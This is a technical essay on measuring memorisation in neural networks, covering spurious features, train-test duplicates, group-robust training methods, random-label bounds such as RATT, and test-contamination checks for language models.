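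Test data can be an even worse guide, because researchers often weaken the correlation there on purpose. Suppose a spurious feature agrees with the label 90% of the time in training but 50% at test, as in the setup of Bayat and colleagues, and a core feature allows 80% accuracy. Someone who takes the correlation from the test data computes a limit of 80%. A model that follows only the spurious feature then appears to exceed that limit by ten points in training.

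If the dataset records the spurious feature, we can check the correlation strength used to compute the limit without new data. We count how often the feature agrees with the label among the examples used in training, after any filtering or resampling, and recompute the limit. If accuracy no longer exceeds the limit, the original correlation strength was wrong.

### The deciding check: fresh data from the same distribution

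Testing the model on new examples from the same distribution can distinguish these causes from memorisation, because no model can be expected to beat the true limit on them. An overlooked feature is as useful on these examples as it was in training, but memorised labels no longer help, because the new examples' labels were not used in training.

Suppose the computed limit is 85% and training accuracy is 87.4%. If we ignore sampling error, accuracy on fresh data can be read as follows:

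| Accuracy on fresh data | Interpretation |
|---|---|
| 87.4% | The computed limit is at least 2.4 points too low, and there is no sign of memorisation. |
| 86.2% | The limit is at least 1.2 points too low, and fitting individual labels added 1.2 points. |
| 85% | Fitting individual labels added 2.4 points, which accounts for the whole excess. |
| 80% | Fitting individual labels added 7.4 points, but the limit could still be too low. |

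The check uses accuracy on all the fresh examples, not just the minority ones. With 1,000 fresh examples, the standard error of this accuracy is about 1.1 percentage points, so reliably telling the first and third rows apart takes several thousand examples.

The fresh examples must have the same mix of sources and the same preprocessing as the training set, and those in an official test set may not. Vangala and colleagues also tried to predict the labels in a collection of chest X-rays from file properties. Balanced accuracy was 99.2% in cross-validation, which tests on held-out parts of the training set, but 49.6% on the official test set. Someone who used the official test set as fresh data would see the advantage vanish and might wrongly blame memorisation. Setting aside a random part of the original data before training is safer.

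Even a random part fails as a check if it shares duplicates with the training set. Let A be the model's training accuracy, B its accuracy on truly new examples, and d the share of held-out examples that have a copy with the same label in the training set. If the model treats copies alike and the duplicated examples are typical, then

held-out accuracy = dA + (1 − d)B.

The gap between training and held-out accuracy shrinks from A − B to (1 − d)(A − B). With A = 87.4%, B = 85% and d = 0.9, held-out accuracy is about 87.2%. Memorisation then looks like the use of an overlooked feature, so the check fails to detect it.

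In *Do We Train on Test Data?* (2019), Barz and Denzler found that 10% of the test images in CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, had duplicates or very similar images in the training set. A ResNet-110 network misclassified 2.9% of these test images, compared with 26.1% of the whole test set. Replacing them with new images raised the network's overall error to 29.2%.

Copies with conflicting labels instead make the gap too large. *When does dough become a bagel?* (2022) reports that 831 training images in ImageNet are exact duplicates of validation images but have different labels. A model that memorises the training label of such an image gets the validation copy wrong.

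Removing near-identical images may not fix the check. Vangala and colleagues removed the 460 of 1,600 test images that closely matched a training image, and the average balanced accuracy of nine networks rose by 0.9 points. They took this as evidence that the networks' performance did not depend on memorisation. But 95.5% of the 201 test images they could trace to a patient had another slice from the same patient in the training set, so the networks could still have recognised patients.

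*Does the Quantum Layer Help?* examined version 2 of the Kaggle brain-tumour collection and found copies of 79% of its test images in the training set. Most of the copies were mirrored or rotated, so the pixel-by-pixel comparison that Vangala and colleagues used would probably miss them. Keeping each patient's images together in the same set, either training or test, lowered accuracy by 3.3 to 7.8 points.

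Searching for duplicates can also flag too many images. A common method that compares short image fingerprints marked 93% of the chest X-ray test images as duplicates, although Vangala and colleagues found no duplicates when they compared pixels. When the origin of the data is recorded, splitting it by patient, photographer or recording session is more reliable than searching for similar images.

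No clear boundary separates duplicates from examples that are merely similar. Feldman and Zhang found 1,462 ImageNet test images whose predictions depended significantly on particular memorised training images, and for 1,298 of them the prediction depended on just one. How to divide the data depends on the model's intended use. If it will diagnose new patients, the fresh data must come from new patients, and the limit must be computed for new patients too.

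## When the limit is close to 100%: telling memorised exceptions from a learned core feature

When the core feature determines the label, the all-features limit is 100%, so training accuracy cannot exceed it. A network can then reach the limit either by recognising cows and camels or by following the background and memorising the exceptions.

If the background matches the animal in 90% of photographs, the spurious-only limit is 90%, so a network with 98% training accuracy must have used something besides the background. But it could have recognised some of the animals, memorised some of the exceptions, or done both.

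### Accuracy on new minority examples

Testing a network on new minority examples shows whether it memorised the exceptions or learned the core feature. In a new photograph of a camel on grass, the background suggests the wrong label, and the network has no memorised label to use. A network that reliably classifies such photographs as camels must be using the animal itself.

The table compares four networks that all have 100% training accuracy on data with 90% majority examples.

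| What the network has learned | New majority examples | New minority examples | New examples in the training mix | Average memorisation score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The animal | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| The background, with all exceptions memorised | 100% | 0% | 90% | 0.10 |
| The background, and the animal well enough to get half of the exceptions right | 100% | 50% | 95% | 0.05 |
| Nothing general, with every label memorised | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0.50 |

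Overall accuracy can hide the problem, since a network can score 95% while getting half of the new minority examples wrong. Minority accuracy also has to be read alongside majority accuracy, because a network that has memorised every label and guesses on new photographs gets 50% of the minority right too.

As with the whole training set, the gap between training and held-out accuracy within a group estimates that group's average memorisation score. If overall training accuracy is 100%, it is 100% in every group, so only the held-out examples need group labels. These examples can come from a test set with a different mix of groups, if the photographs within each group are of the same kind as in training. Finding enough of them is difficult. Waterbirds has only 56 training photographs of waterbirds on land, so holding out a fifth would give 11 photographs for the check, each counting for nine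 percentage points of accuracy.

Low accuracy on new minority examples does not by itself prove memorisation. You et al. trained a ResNet-50 on Waterbirds that classified 47.8% of landbirds on water correctly in training and 35.7% in testing. For waterbirds on land, it got 69.6% right in training and 57.0% in testing. These gaps of 12 to 13 points suggest some memorisation, but most of the error rate on new minority examples was already present in training. The network's overall training accuracy, calculated from the group counts, was 95.2%, almost exactly the 95.0% achievable from the background alone. Yet it was not simply following the background, because it got 127 minority photographs right and 118 majority photographs wrong.

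The comparison also changes if the limit is close to but below 100%. Suppose the core feature is normally distributed around +2 or −2 with variance 1, and the spurious feature agrees with the label in 99% of examples. The all-features limit is 99.7%, but the rule that reaches it misclassifies 19.7% of minority examples, compared with 2.3% for a rule that uses only the core feature. A network with 80% accuracy on new minority examples may therefore have learned the best rule for average accuracy. Even so, if it fits every minority training example, it has memorised about a fifth of them.

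### Larger models and the preference for less memorisation

In 2020, Sagawa and colleagues found that making a model larger can raise its error on minority groups. For CelebA, they trained a small image network, ResNet10, at widths from 1 to 96. For Waterbirds, they trained a logistic regression on between 1 and 10,000 random features, computed from a fixed, pretrained network's representation of each image. They gave every group equal weight in training.

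| Dataset | Best small model: worst-group training error | Best small model: worst-group test error | Large models with zero training error: worst-group test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 12.4% | 25.6% | over 60% |
| Waterbirds | 17.7% | 26.6% | 42.4% at best |

Average test error fell as the models grew, so it did not reveal the memorisation in the worst groups. Since the large models made no training errors, their average memorisation score in the worst group was over 0.6 on CelebA and at least 0.42 on Waterbirds. The worst groups were also the smallest, blond men in CelebA and waterbirds on land in Waterbirds.

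Without equal group weights, worst-group error was high at every model size, so small models do not avoid shortcuts in general. With equal weights, errors on the minority counted more in the training loss. A small model could reduce them only by learning patterns that also worked for the majority, while a large model could memorise the minority instead.

A large model may memorise exceptions even when it could have learned the core feature. Sagawa and colleagues attribute this to large models' tendency towards solutions that need less memorisation. A noisy core feature is misleading on many majority examples too, so if the minority is small enough, a model that relies on the background has fewer exceptions to memorise than one that relies on the core feature.

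They made this argument precise for linear models with one core number, one spurious number and many noise numbers. When many solutions fit the training set perfectly, the logistic regression they analyse converges to the one that separates the classes by a fixed margin with the smallest weights. To memorise an example, the model puts weight on that example's particular combination of noise numbers. With enough noise numbers, these combinations barely overlap, so the extra weight hardly affects any other prediction.

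Each memorised example adds to the total size of the weights. The squared size of the weights needs to grow only with the number of minority examples if the model uses only the spurious feature, but it grows with the size of the whole training set if the model uses only the core feature. When at most one example in 2,001 belongs to the minority and the spurious feature is much less noisy than the core feature, the theorem gives a worst-group test error of at least two-thirds for a large enough model. Giving the minority more weight in the loss does not help, because it does not change which solution has the smallest weights.

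Removing majority examples leaves a network with fewer examples to memorise when it uses the core feature. Results on CelebA fit the explanation that networks prefer solutions needing less memorisation. A large network trained on a balanced 3.4% of the data had a worst-group test error of 15.1%, compared with 25.6% for the small network trained on all the data with equal group weights. Their average errors were almost the same, at 11.1% and 11.3%. However, balancing also makes gender uninformative about hair colour, which could reduce reliance on gender even without any preference for less memorisation.

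### A model whose core feature leaves no exceptions

Bayat and colleagues showed that training can favour the shortcut even when the core feature determines the label. A preference for memorising the fewest examples should not produce this result, because a model that uses the core feature has nothing to memorise.

The spurious feature in their mathematical model has a scale factor γ, which makes it more prominent than the core feature. The example-specific features are d random numbers with standard deviation σ_ε. In their demonstration, the spurious attribute agreed with the label in 90% of training examples and γ was 5. They compared ordinary training in two scenarios:

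- Without example-specific features, the model first learned the spurious feature and got nearly all majority examples right. To reduce the remaining errors, it had to give more weight to the core feature, and it ended up classifying new minority examples correctly.
- With example-specific features, training began in the same way, but the model then used the random numbers to fit the minority examples. Its training loss reached zero, and it failed on new minority examples.

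They also repeated the demonstration with two spurious features. Ordinary training with example-specific features then did no better than guessing on the smallest groups.

Their theorem covers a linear model trained with log loss and a penalty of λ/2 times the squared size of its weights. The number of training examples n grows without limit, λ shrinks to zero more slowly than 1/√n, and the spurious attribute agrees with the label in more than 50.1% of training examples. The model then classifies every training example correctly. What it predicts for new examples depends on the example-specific features:

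- If σ_ε tends to zero, the model predicts the true label.
- If σ_ε stays above zero, d is much larger than log n, and γ is much larger than σ_ε√(d/m), where m is the number of majority examples, the model predicts the spurious attribute.

With a 90% correlation, the second result matches the network in the table above that memorised all the exceptions. This network gets every new minority example wrong but still scores 90% on new data from the training distribution.

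The theorem's proof assumes that the core feature exactly equals the label, although the general description of the data allows this feature to be noisy. The assumption matters because, with a noisy core feature and no example-specific features, no rule could classify every new example correctly.

The condition on d also appears too weak. A million training examples with a 90% correlation include 100,000 exceptions. The natural logarithm of a million is about 14, so 1,000 random features would seem to meet the condition easily, yet a linear model cannot memorise 100,000 exceptions with 1,000 adjustable weights. The model presumably also needs enough random features for the number of exceptions.

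A calculation shows why training might produce a solution that memorises 100 examples rather than one that memorises none. There are 1,000 examples, 100 of them exceptions, and γ = 5. Each example includes 1,000 random numbers, each with variance 1. Every example must receive a score of at least 1 in favour of its own label.

| Solution | Squared weight on the core or spurious feature | Squared weight on the random numbers | Total |
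|---|---|---|---|
| Use the core feature | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Use the spurious feature and memorise 100 exceptions | 0.04 | 0.40 | 0.44 |

The spurious feature is five times as large, so a weight of 0.2 is enough for the majority, but that weight gives each exception a score of −1, which the random numbers must raise by 2. If the examples' random numbers do not overlap, this adds 4/1,000 to the squared weights for each exception, or 0.40 in all. The shortcut still has the smaller total, even with memorisation included. This agrees with the proof by Sagawa and colleagues, which is about the size of the weights. The number of memorised examples is only a rough guide to that size.

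### Why memorised exceptions stop the learning

With log loss, each training example changes the weights in proportion to the probability that the model currently assigns to the wrong label. An example that the model already classifies correctly with near certainty has almost no further effect.

Suppose the model in the last calculation has so far learned only the background and reports 90% confidence in every answer. It gives the wrong label a probability of 0.1 on each of the 900 majority examples, for a total push of 90, and 0.9 on each of the 100 exceptions, which also totals 90. The two groups push the background weight in opposite directions, so these pushes cancel out. For the core weight they add up to 180, because the core feature is right in both groups.

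In one training step, the core feature raises the correct label's score for one photograph of a camel on grass by 180 units. The random numbers specific to that photograph raise it by about 0.9 × 1,000 = 900 units, so memorising is about five times as fast.

Once the model assigns 99.9% probability to every training example's label, the total push towards the core feature falls from 180 to 1. Bayat and colleagues call this a loophole, since the exceptions were the main source of that push and memorising them removes it. Without the random numbers, the errors persist until the model learns the core feature.

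### Self-influence on Waterbirds

To look for the same pattern in photographs, Bayat and colleagues estimated memorisation scores, which they also call self-influence, on Waterbirds. They used TRAK, which approximates the effect of each training example from saved copies of a model, so they did not have to retrain the model repeatedly, leaving out one example each time.

After ordinary training, minority photographs had higher self-influence than majority photographs. GroupDRO, a method that minimises the loss of the worst-performing group, lowered the scores of minority groups somewhat, especially for waterbirds on land. Memorisation-aware training, the paper's proposed method, lowered scores overall and made them similar in the majority and minority groups.

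This supports the idea that ordinary networks memorise minority examples in particular. But the results appear only as plots of the distributions, without averages, so they do not show what share of the minority the network memorised. TRAK's scores are also approximations, so it would be useful to check them against the gap between training and held-out accuracy in each group.

### Memorisation-aware training

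The method uses predictions on held-out examples to find out what a shortcut would predict, then trains a new network that gets no credit for repeating it:

1. Split the training set into random halves and train a network on each, in a way that encourages both to rely on shortcuts.
2. For every training example, take the prediction of the network that did not train on it. Convert this into class probabilities, with an adjustable setting for how confident they are.
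3. Calibrate the probabilities by checking how often each predicted class matches each true label.
4. Train a new network, adding the logarithm of the calibrated probability to its score for each class before calculating the loss.
5. Stop training according to worst-group accuracy on a validation set, using either known groups or groups inferred from the held-out mistakes.

Suppose the held-out prediction for a camel on grass is 90% "cow" and 10% "camel". Adding the logarithms of these probabilities lowers the log-odds of "camel" by ln 9, or 2.2, so the new network has to favour "camel" by 6.8 to give it a probability of 99%. For a camel on sand, with the percentages reversed, the adjustment helps and 2.4 is enough. If the background and the animal are independent given the label, their contributions to the log-odds add up. The adjustment already supplies the background's contribution, so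 the new network does best by learning only the animal's. But if the held-out predictions also reflect the animal, learning the core feature reduces the new network's loss by less.

Adding to the scores has an advantage over weighting the examples. In a small test with 100 points, Bayat and colleagues found that reweighting the examples changed the path of training but not the solution it approached, while adding to the scores led to a different solution. This matches the finding that giving minority examples extra weight fails in large models.

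The table gives worst-group test accuracy when group labels are available for the validation set. GroupDRO also uses group labels for the training examples.

| Dataset | Ordinary training | Memorisation-aware training | GroupDRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 72.6% | 88.1% | 86.5% |
| CelebA | 47.2% | 90.5% | 88.3% |
| MultiNLI | 67.9% | 74.6% | 73.4% |
| CivilComments | 69.5% | 74.0% | 73.8% |

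Average accuracy fell on the first three datasets, most on Waterbirds, from 97.3% to 90.4%. Some loss is unsurprising because the shortcut helps on the majority. Without group labels, the method still reached 88.1% on Waterbirds and 89.9% on CelebA, but only 68.1% on CivilComments, where ordinary training reached 67.2%.

These gains do not prove that memorisation caused the original failures. The method removes the reward for relying on a shortcut, so it could also help a network that relies on the background without memorising many exceptions.

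### Memorisation in particular neurons

If a few parts of a network store the exceptions, disabling those parts should affect minority examples from the training set more than new minority examples. You et al. tested this on the ResNet-50 described above by zeroing the channels (units that each detect one pattern across the image) with the largest weights or the largest effect on the loss.

Disabling two channels changed training accuracy on one minority group by 12.0 points, while disabling up to three changed it by at most 2.2 points on any majority group. Disabling the three channels with the largest weights lowered training accuracy on waterbirds on land by 10.7 points but changed test accuracy on the same group by only 0.3 points. If those channels helped to recognise waterbirds in general, disabling them should have affected both accuracies.

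These changes involve few photographs, though. The 10.7-point fall for waterbirds on land is six of 56 photographs, and the 0.9-point change for landbirds on land is a net 33 of 3,498. For landbirds on water, disabling the same three channels changed test accuracy slightly more than training accuracy, by 2.2 points against 1.6. The network had also fitted only about half of the minority examples in training, so the experiment did not test a network that had memorised all its exceptions.

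You et al. then tried to counter this memorisation by training the network further. At the start of each pass through the data, they copied the network, disabled 0.01% of the copy's channels, and trained the original so that the two produced similar internal features. Worst-group accuracy rose from 64.0% to 80.9% on Waterbirds and from 47.0% to 57.8% on CelebA.

Part of the Waterbirds gain came from using squared error on the labels in the extra training, which reached only 71.3% with the usual log loss. Timing also mattered, as starting the extra training after 30 passes instead of 40 gave 65.9%.

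Nanfack and Belilovsky (2025), in *FairDropout*, looked for memorisation in a ResNet-50 trained on CelebA. For 100 pictures of blond men and 100 of people from other groups, they disabled channels one at a time until the network's prediction changed, choosing channels that had little effect on other pictures. They had to disable considerably fewer channels for blond men. This could be a sign of memorisation, but the network's predictions may simply have been less confident for blond men, so that a smaller disturbance was enough to change them.

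In a further experiment, disabling the channels found for each blond man in turn improved worst-group test accuracy in about 75% of cases. If those channels had been detecting blond hair in general, disabling them should have lowered it.

Their training method, FairDropout, sets aside neurons for memorisation. In one layer, all examples share some neurons, and each training example also gets its own fixed, random selection from the rest. The network can then memorise exceptions using these selected neurons, which are switched off at test time. On CelebA, worst-group test accuracy was about 45% with these neurons on and 80% with them off. Both figures come from the same trained network, so differences in training cannot explain the gap.

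The improvement over well-tuned ordinary training was smaller. In a comparison without group labels, averaged over three runs, worst-group accuracy rose from 69.1% to 75.6% on CelebA, from 57.6% to 77.8% on Waterbirds, and from 68.6% to 70.6% on a set of chest X-rays. Raising the share of common neurons from 20% to 50%, with other settings held fixed, lowered the CelebA result from 71.7% to 56.1%. Nanfack and Belilovsky acknowledge that they assume, but have not shown, that the common neurons do little memorising.

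### Choosing training data by difficulty

In *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, Fazla and Hashemi (2026) used estimated memorisation scores to select a small training set. They estimated each example's score by averaging its loss over training, and they cite a proof that this kind of average bounds the memorisation score.

A single average mostly shows whether an example fits the shortcut, so they calculated two averages. The first comes from a network trained to rely on the shortcut, with extra weight on the examples that are easiest for it to learn. The second comes from a network trained as in memorisation-aware training, where adding the first network's log-probabilities to the second network's scores pushes the second network towards the core feature. They selected examples that were hard for the shortcut network, then filled the remaining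 places from the other examples according to how hard their core features were to learn.

An ordinary network trained on the selected 10% of the data had much better worst-group accuracy than one trained on the full set with balanced classes:

| Dataset | Full training set | Selected 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 81.2% | 91.9% |
| Coloured digits with a 99.5% correlation | 56.6% | 83.4% |
| MetaShift (cats and dogs, indoors or outdoors) | 73.2% | 79.4% |
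| UrbanCars-B | 66.0% | 84.3% |

For Waterbirds, 10% is about 480 photographs. If the method finds all 240 minority examples in the training set, they make up half of the selection, and the background matches the label only half the time. The gain may therefore come from rebalancing the groups rather than from anything specific to memorisation. A random selection balanced with known group labels did slightly better on Waterbirds (92.7%) and almost as well on UrbanCars-B (84.0%). It did worse on MetaShift (70.1%) and the coloured digits (71.7%), so choosing examples by difficulty may help there.

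Comparing such gains across papers is risky because the starting points differ so much. After ordinary training, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 57.6% in the comparison used by Nanfack and Belilovsky, but 81.2% for Fazla and Hashemi's class-balanced network. That difference of almost 24 points is larger than FairDropout's 20-point gain on the same dataset.

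## Adding randomly labelled examples to create a known limit

When the limit is unknown, or so close to 100% that training accuracy cannot clearly exceed it, we can add examples whose limit we know. If we label each added example by coin toss, we expect no general rule to match more than half of those labels. Accuracy above 50% on the added examples, or above 1/k with k equally likely classes, therefore measures memorisation directly.

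Because the added labels are coin tosses, every rule has an expected accuracy of 50% on examples left out of training. On average, the model's excess over 50% on the added examples therefore equals its average memorisation score on them. A model that matches 53% of the added labels has an average score of about 0.03 on those examples. On real labels, the excess over the limit is only a lower bound on the average memorisation score.

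### Networks trained only on random labels

The idea goes back to Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*. They replaced every CIFAR-10 label with one chosen at random from the ten classes, then trained standard networks. A small version of Inception, an image network, matched 100% of the random training labels but only 9.78% of the test labels, which is about chance. With the true labels and the same settings, it scored 100% in training and 85.75% in testing. On ImageNet, a larger Inception network matched 95.2% of about a million random labels drawn from 1,000 classes.

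Zhang and colleagues did not have to change the training settings to fit random labels, and training took only a small constant factor longer. They were challenging statistical theory, in which some bounds on test error depend on Rademacher complexity. This measures how well the best model in a family can match random labels. If a family can match nearly all of them, those bounds allow any test error.

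Networks trained on random labels do not learn a shared rule. Attri and Guth (2026), in *Memorization in image classification*, trained 20 networks from different starting points on CIFAR-10 images with the same random labels. The networks agreed on the training images, but on new images they disagreed more and more as their confidence grew. Networks trained on the true labels mostly agreed on new images too.

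A network that can memorise 50,000 random labels doesn't have to memorise anything when the labels follow a pattern it can learn. To find out how much it memorises in that case, we need real and random labels in the same training set.

### RATT: a bound from mixed training data

Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2021), in *RATT*, proposed such a mixture. The name stands for "Randomly Assign, Train and Track":

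1. Take unlabelled examples from the same source as the training set and give each a random label.
2. Train on the original ("clean") examples and the added ones together.
3. Record the error on each part separately.

Their aim was to bound a model's error on new data without a labelled test set. The main theorem covers two classes, n clean examples and m randomly labelled ones, with m smaller than n. It assumes that training finds the classifier with the fewest errors on the combined set, out of all those the model can represent. Write E_clean and E_random for that classifier's errors on the two parts, and E_new for its expected error on new examples from the clean distribution. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ,

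E_new ≤ E_clean + 1 − 2E_random + (√2 E_random + 2 + m/2n) √(ln(4/δ)/m).

The last term allows for sampling error. The rest follows from splitting the added examples into those whose random label happens to be correct and those whose label is wrong, about half each:

- Training fits the classifier to the wrong labels too, so it should match them at least as often as it would match wrong labels on new examples. With two classes, matching a wrong label is the same as making an error. E_new is therefore at most 1 − E_wrong, where E_wrong is the error on the wrongly labelled half.
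- The correctly labelled half is like a further sample of clean training data, so its error is about E_clean. E_random is the average over both halves, which makes E_wrong about 2E_random − E_clean.

Substituting the second result into the first gives the bound. "Correct" here means the label the original process would have assigned, including any mistakes, so the bound does not require knowing the Bayes error of the real data.

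To prove the first point, Garg and colleagues compare the trained classifier with a second one, which would be the best choice if the wrong labels had not yet been drawn. The trained classifier makes no more errors than the second on the actual combined set. The second does not depend on the particular wrong labels, so it does about equally well on those and on new ones. The trained classifier must therefore do at least as well on the actual wrong labels as on new ones, apart from sampling error.

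Suppose a model has an error of 2% on the clean examples and 47% on the random ones. Before the sampling term, the bound on its error for new examples is 8%, from 2% + (100% − 2 × 47%). With 50,000 clean and 10,000 random examples and 90% confidence, the sampling term adds 5.3 points, raising the bound to 13.3%. With a tenth as many of each, it adds 16.8 points.

The same figures give an upper bound on how much of the clean data the model has memorised, whereas the comparison with the Bayes limit gives a lower bound. The model's error is at most 8% on new examples and 2% on the clean training examples. The gap, which estimates the average memorisation score of the clean examples, is therefore at most six percentage points. In general, for two classes, the average score is at most twice the excess accuracy on the random labels.

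Adding randomly labelled examples also works when the all-features limit is 100%. The network described earlier, which follows the background and memorises every exception, has an average memorisation score of 0.10. If the bound holds, such a network would have to match at least 55% of the added random labels.

With k classes, the term 1 − 2E_random becomes k times the accuracy on random labels, minus one. Each percentage point of that accuracy above chance therefore adds k points to the bound. With ten classes, an accuracy of 12% instead of 10% adds 20 points.

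The theorem needs an assumption for deep networks, because ordinary training does not exactly minimise the number of errors. Garg and colleagues assume that, apart from sampling error, a network matches wrong labels on training examples at least as often as it matches wrong labels on new examples. They prove a similar bound for linear models trained by gradient descent, under a mild stability condition. The assumption is plausible for deep networks, since training pushes them to fit the labels they are given, and the bound held in every reported experiment.

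### Why training has to stop early

In most of these experiments, the random set was 20% the size of the clean set. The table gives results for fully connected networks (MLPs) and ResNets on ten-class problems.

| Dataset | Network | Accuracy predicted by the bound, without the sampling term | Actual accuracy on new examples | Best accuracy after training on clean data only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
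| MNIST | MLP | 93.1% | 97.4% | 97.9% |
| MNIST | ResNet | 96.8% | 98.8% | 98.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | MLP | 48.4% | 54.2% | 60.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet | 76.4% | 88.9% | 92.3% |

Including the sampling term would lower each prediction by another 30.7 points, so the guarantee for the ResNet on CIFAR-10 is only 45.7%. The predictions are more useful as estimates than as guarantees. They also show that these networks memorised little. For example, the ResNet's prediction of 76.4% is possible only if it matched at most 12.4% of the random labels, compared with 10% by chance.

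On IMDb, a set of film reviews to classify as positive or negative, the bound for the language model BERT was 79.8%. Its actual accuracy was 88.04%, and the best achievable accuracy with clean data was 92.45%.

These results depend on early stopping. If a network trains until it fits every label, both training errors are zero and the bound on error for new data is 100%. That bound correctly reflects that the network memorised all the random labels, but it gives no information about new data. Stopping early helps because networks usually fit labels that follow a pattern before they fit arbitrary ones. When Attri and Guth trained on all of CIFAR-10, their fitted curves reached 95% training accuracy after about 12 passes through the data with true labels and 36 with random ones.

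In *Reason to Rote*, Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) found the same order in small language models trained from scratch. In one task, a model learned to add two four-digit numbers from 40,000 sums, 5% of which had wrong answers. Every digit of a wrong answer differed from the correct one, so a model that added correctly would match none of them. After 4,000 training steps, the model gave the correct first digit for nearly all of these sums, although it had seen only wrong answers to them. After about 5,000 steps it began to switch to the wrong answers, and by the end of training it had memorised nearly all of them, while its accuracy on new sums was still almost perfect.

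A test would have found almost no memorisation of the wrong labels at step 4,000 and almost complete memorisation at the end. A random-label score therefore applies only to the model at the point where training stopped. Measuring memorisation in a model that trains for 100 passes requires including the randomly labelled examples in all 100.

### How many examples to add, and where

Using more randomly labelled examples makes the measurement more precise. With two classes, the standard error of accuracy at chance is 1.6 percentage points for 1,000 examples and 0.5 for 10,000. Accuracy three points above chance is therefore weak evidence of memorisation with 1,000 examples but conclusive with 10,000.

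But the added noise also changes the training. Adding 10,000 random examples to 50,000 from pooled Colored MNIST lowers the all-features limit for the combined set from 85% to 79.2%. The best answer for each image stays the same, but the confidence that minimises log loss falls, for example from 94% to 87% when shape and colour agree. The noise may also reduce accuracy, since the ResNet lost 3.4 points on CIFAR-10 (last two columns of the table above). Garg and colleagues found that random labels hurt a very wide network on two-class MNIST when it fitted them all, but hardly affected it with early stopping or weight decay (a penalty on large weights).

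The added examples should have the same mix of groups as the training set. Suppose a training set has 500 photographs with grass, of which 450 show cows and 50 show camels. If we add 500 camels on grass with random labels, the share of grass photographs labelled "cow" falls from 90% to 70%, which weakens the shortcut we wanted to study. Keeping the original mix avoids this but leaves few examples in small groups. For waterbirds on land, adding 20% means about 11 photographs, so the standard error is 15 points.

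Random labels should be drawn uniformly from the classes, even if the real classes are unbalanced. If 95% of the added labels were "cow", a model could match 95% of them by always answering "cow", so its score on the added examples would depend on its general rule as well as on memorisation.

If there are no spare unlabelled examples, we can redraw some existing labels at random instead. Some of these will stay the same by chance. *Decoding Generalization from Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) gives the expected share of labels that change as p − p/K, where p is the share redrawn and K is the number of classes. Redrawing 10% of the labels in a ten-class dataset therefore changes 9% of all labels on average. The accuracy we expect without memorisation depends on which examples we count. In this dataset, a model that has memorised nothing matches 10% of all redrawn labels on average,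 but if it predicts every original label correctly, it matches none of the changed ones.

### A shortcut passes the test

A model can score low on random labels without having learned the core feature. On pooled Colored MNIST, a rule that follows only colour has an error of 15% on clean examples and 50% on random ones. It has memorised nothing, and the bound on its error for new examples is 15%, apart from sampling error. This bound holds for new images from the training environments, but the theorem does not cover the test environment, where the colours are mostly reversed. Detecting a shortcut still requires new minority examples.

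### Random labels on a separate output

In *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, Becker, Konrad and colleagues (2026) gave every ordinary training example a second, random label instead of adding noisy examples. An extra output layer, or head, learns to predict the random label from the network's internal features. The head's errors adjust only the head, so the rest of the network trains as usual on the real labels.

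The main test used a Vision Transformer on ImageNet with 100,000 possible random labels, each shared by about 13 images. Chance accuracy was 0.001%, but by the end of training the head predicted about 70% of the random labels correctly. Its accuracy began to rise shortly before training and test accuracy on the real labels diverged.

A large head might memorise the labels by itself, so Becker and colleagues froze the network at different stages of training and trained a new head each time. The head failed on an untrained network, so its later success depended on what the network had learned. Heads attached after the first layer also predicted almost nothing, while those on later layers did well. However, larger heads recovered more labels from the same kind of network, so a score of 70% does not mean that the network has memorised 70% of the images.

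They also compared the head with a more direct measure, accuracy on training images with deliberately wrong labels. With 10% label noise, strengthening dropout, weight decay or label smoothing (three standard ways to limit overfitting) lowered both measures together.

The head's accuracy agreed much less with Feldman's memorisation score. Across individual CIFAR-100 images, the correlation between them was only 0.08, even though repeated estimates of the head's accuracy on each image correlated at about 0.9. The head measures whether the features distinguish one image from another, while Feldman's score measures whether the prediction for an image depends on its own label. A network can have features that identify a particular cow and still classify it correctly without training on its label. The head is useful for comparing training methods or layers, but it can't replace the memorisation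 score.

Becker and colleagues then penalised the network whenever the head succeeded. On ImageNet, this raised test accuracy by 1.5 points to 68.5%. When they reshuffled the random labels on every pass, so that there was nothing to memorise, the gain disappeared. On CIFAR-100, the penalty lowered test accuracy. They suggest that, when there are too few examples, preventing memorisation makes a network rely more on spurious features that happen to be common within a class. However, they did not identify any such features, and they found that duplicates between the training and test sets accounted for part of the drop.

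The penalty also moved some of the memorisation to earlier layers. When it applied only to the last of the Transformer's 12 layers, heads on layers 2 to 6 predicted more of the random labels than they did without it. A single head on the last layer would not have detected this. When RoBERTa, a language model, was trained to classify questions by topic, the head's accuracy was highest at layer 7 even without the penalty.

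*Observational Auditing of Label Privacy* (2025) also leaves the training data unchanged. It draws alternative labels from an estimate of the label probabilities and tests whether the trained model helps tell the real labels from the alternatives. The results matched those of methods that alter the data. But the estimate has to account for spurious features, or a model's use of them will look like memorisation.

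### Known limits for language models

Random answers can also reveal whether a language model has trained on a test set. *DyePack* (Cheng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) puts special phrases into some multiple-choice questions and assigns each phrase a random answer option. A model that never trained on the questions matches each assigned option with probability 1/K, where K is the number of options. With eight phrases and ten options, the chance of matching at least seven is 7.3 in ten million.

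After a single pass of training on the altered test sets, five models each matched seven or eight of the eight phrases. Before this training, none had matched more than one. This is strong evidence that the models were exposed to the test set, but not that they memorised individual examples. Many questions share each phrase, so the models could have learned the link between phrase and answer as a general rule.

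For models that generate text, random sequences provide a limit in bits instead of accuracy. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) studied adapters, small sets of extra weights trained on top of a fixed language model. Each random sequence contained 704 bits of information, so no model can encode new ones in fewer bits on average. The paper therefore counted a training sequence as memorised only if the model encoded it in fewer than 704 bits. On one model, training reduced the bits needed to encode *unseen* random sequences from 1,068 to about 840. The adapter had learned the general statistics of random text, and comparing bits before and after training would have wrongly counted this as memorisation. Using the 704-bit limit avoids that error but misses sequences that the adapter has only partly learned.

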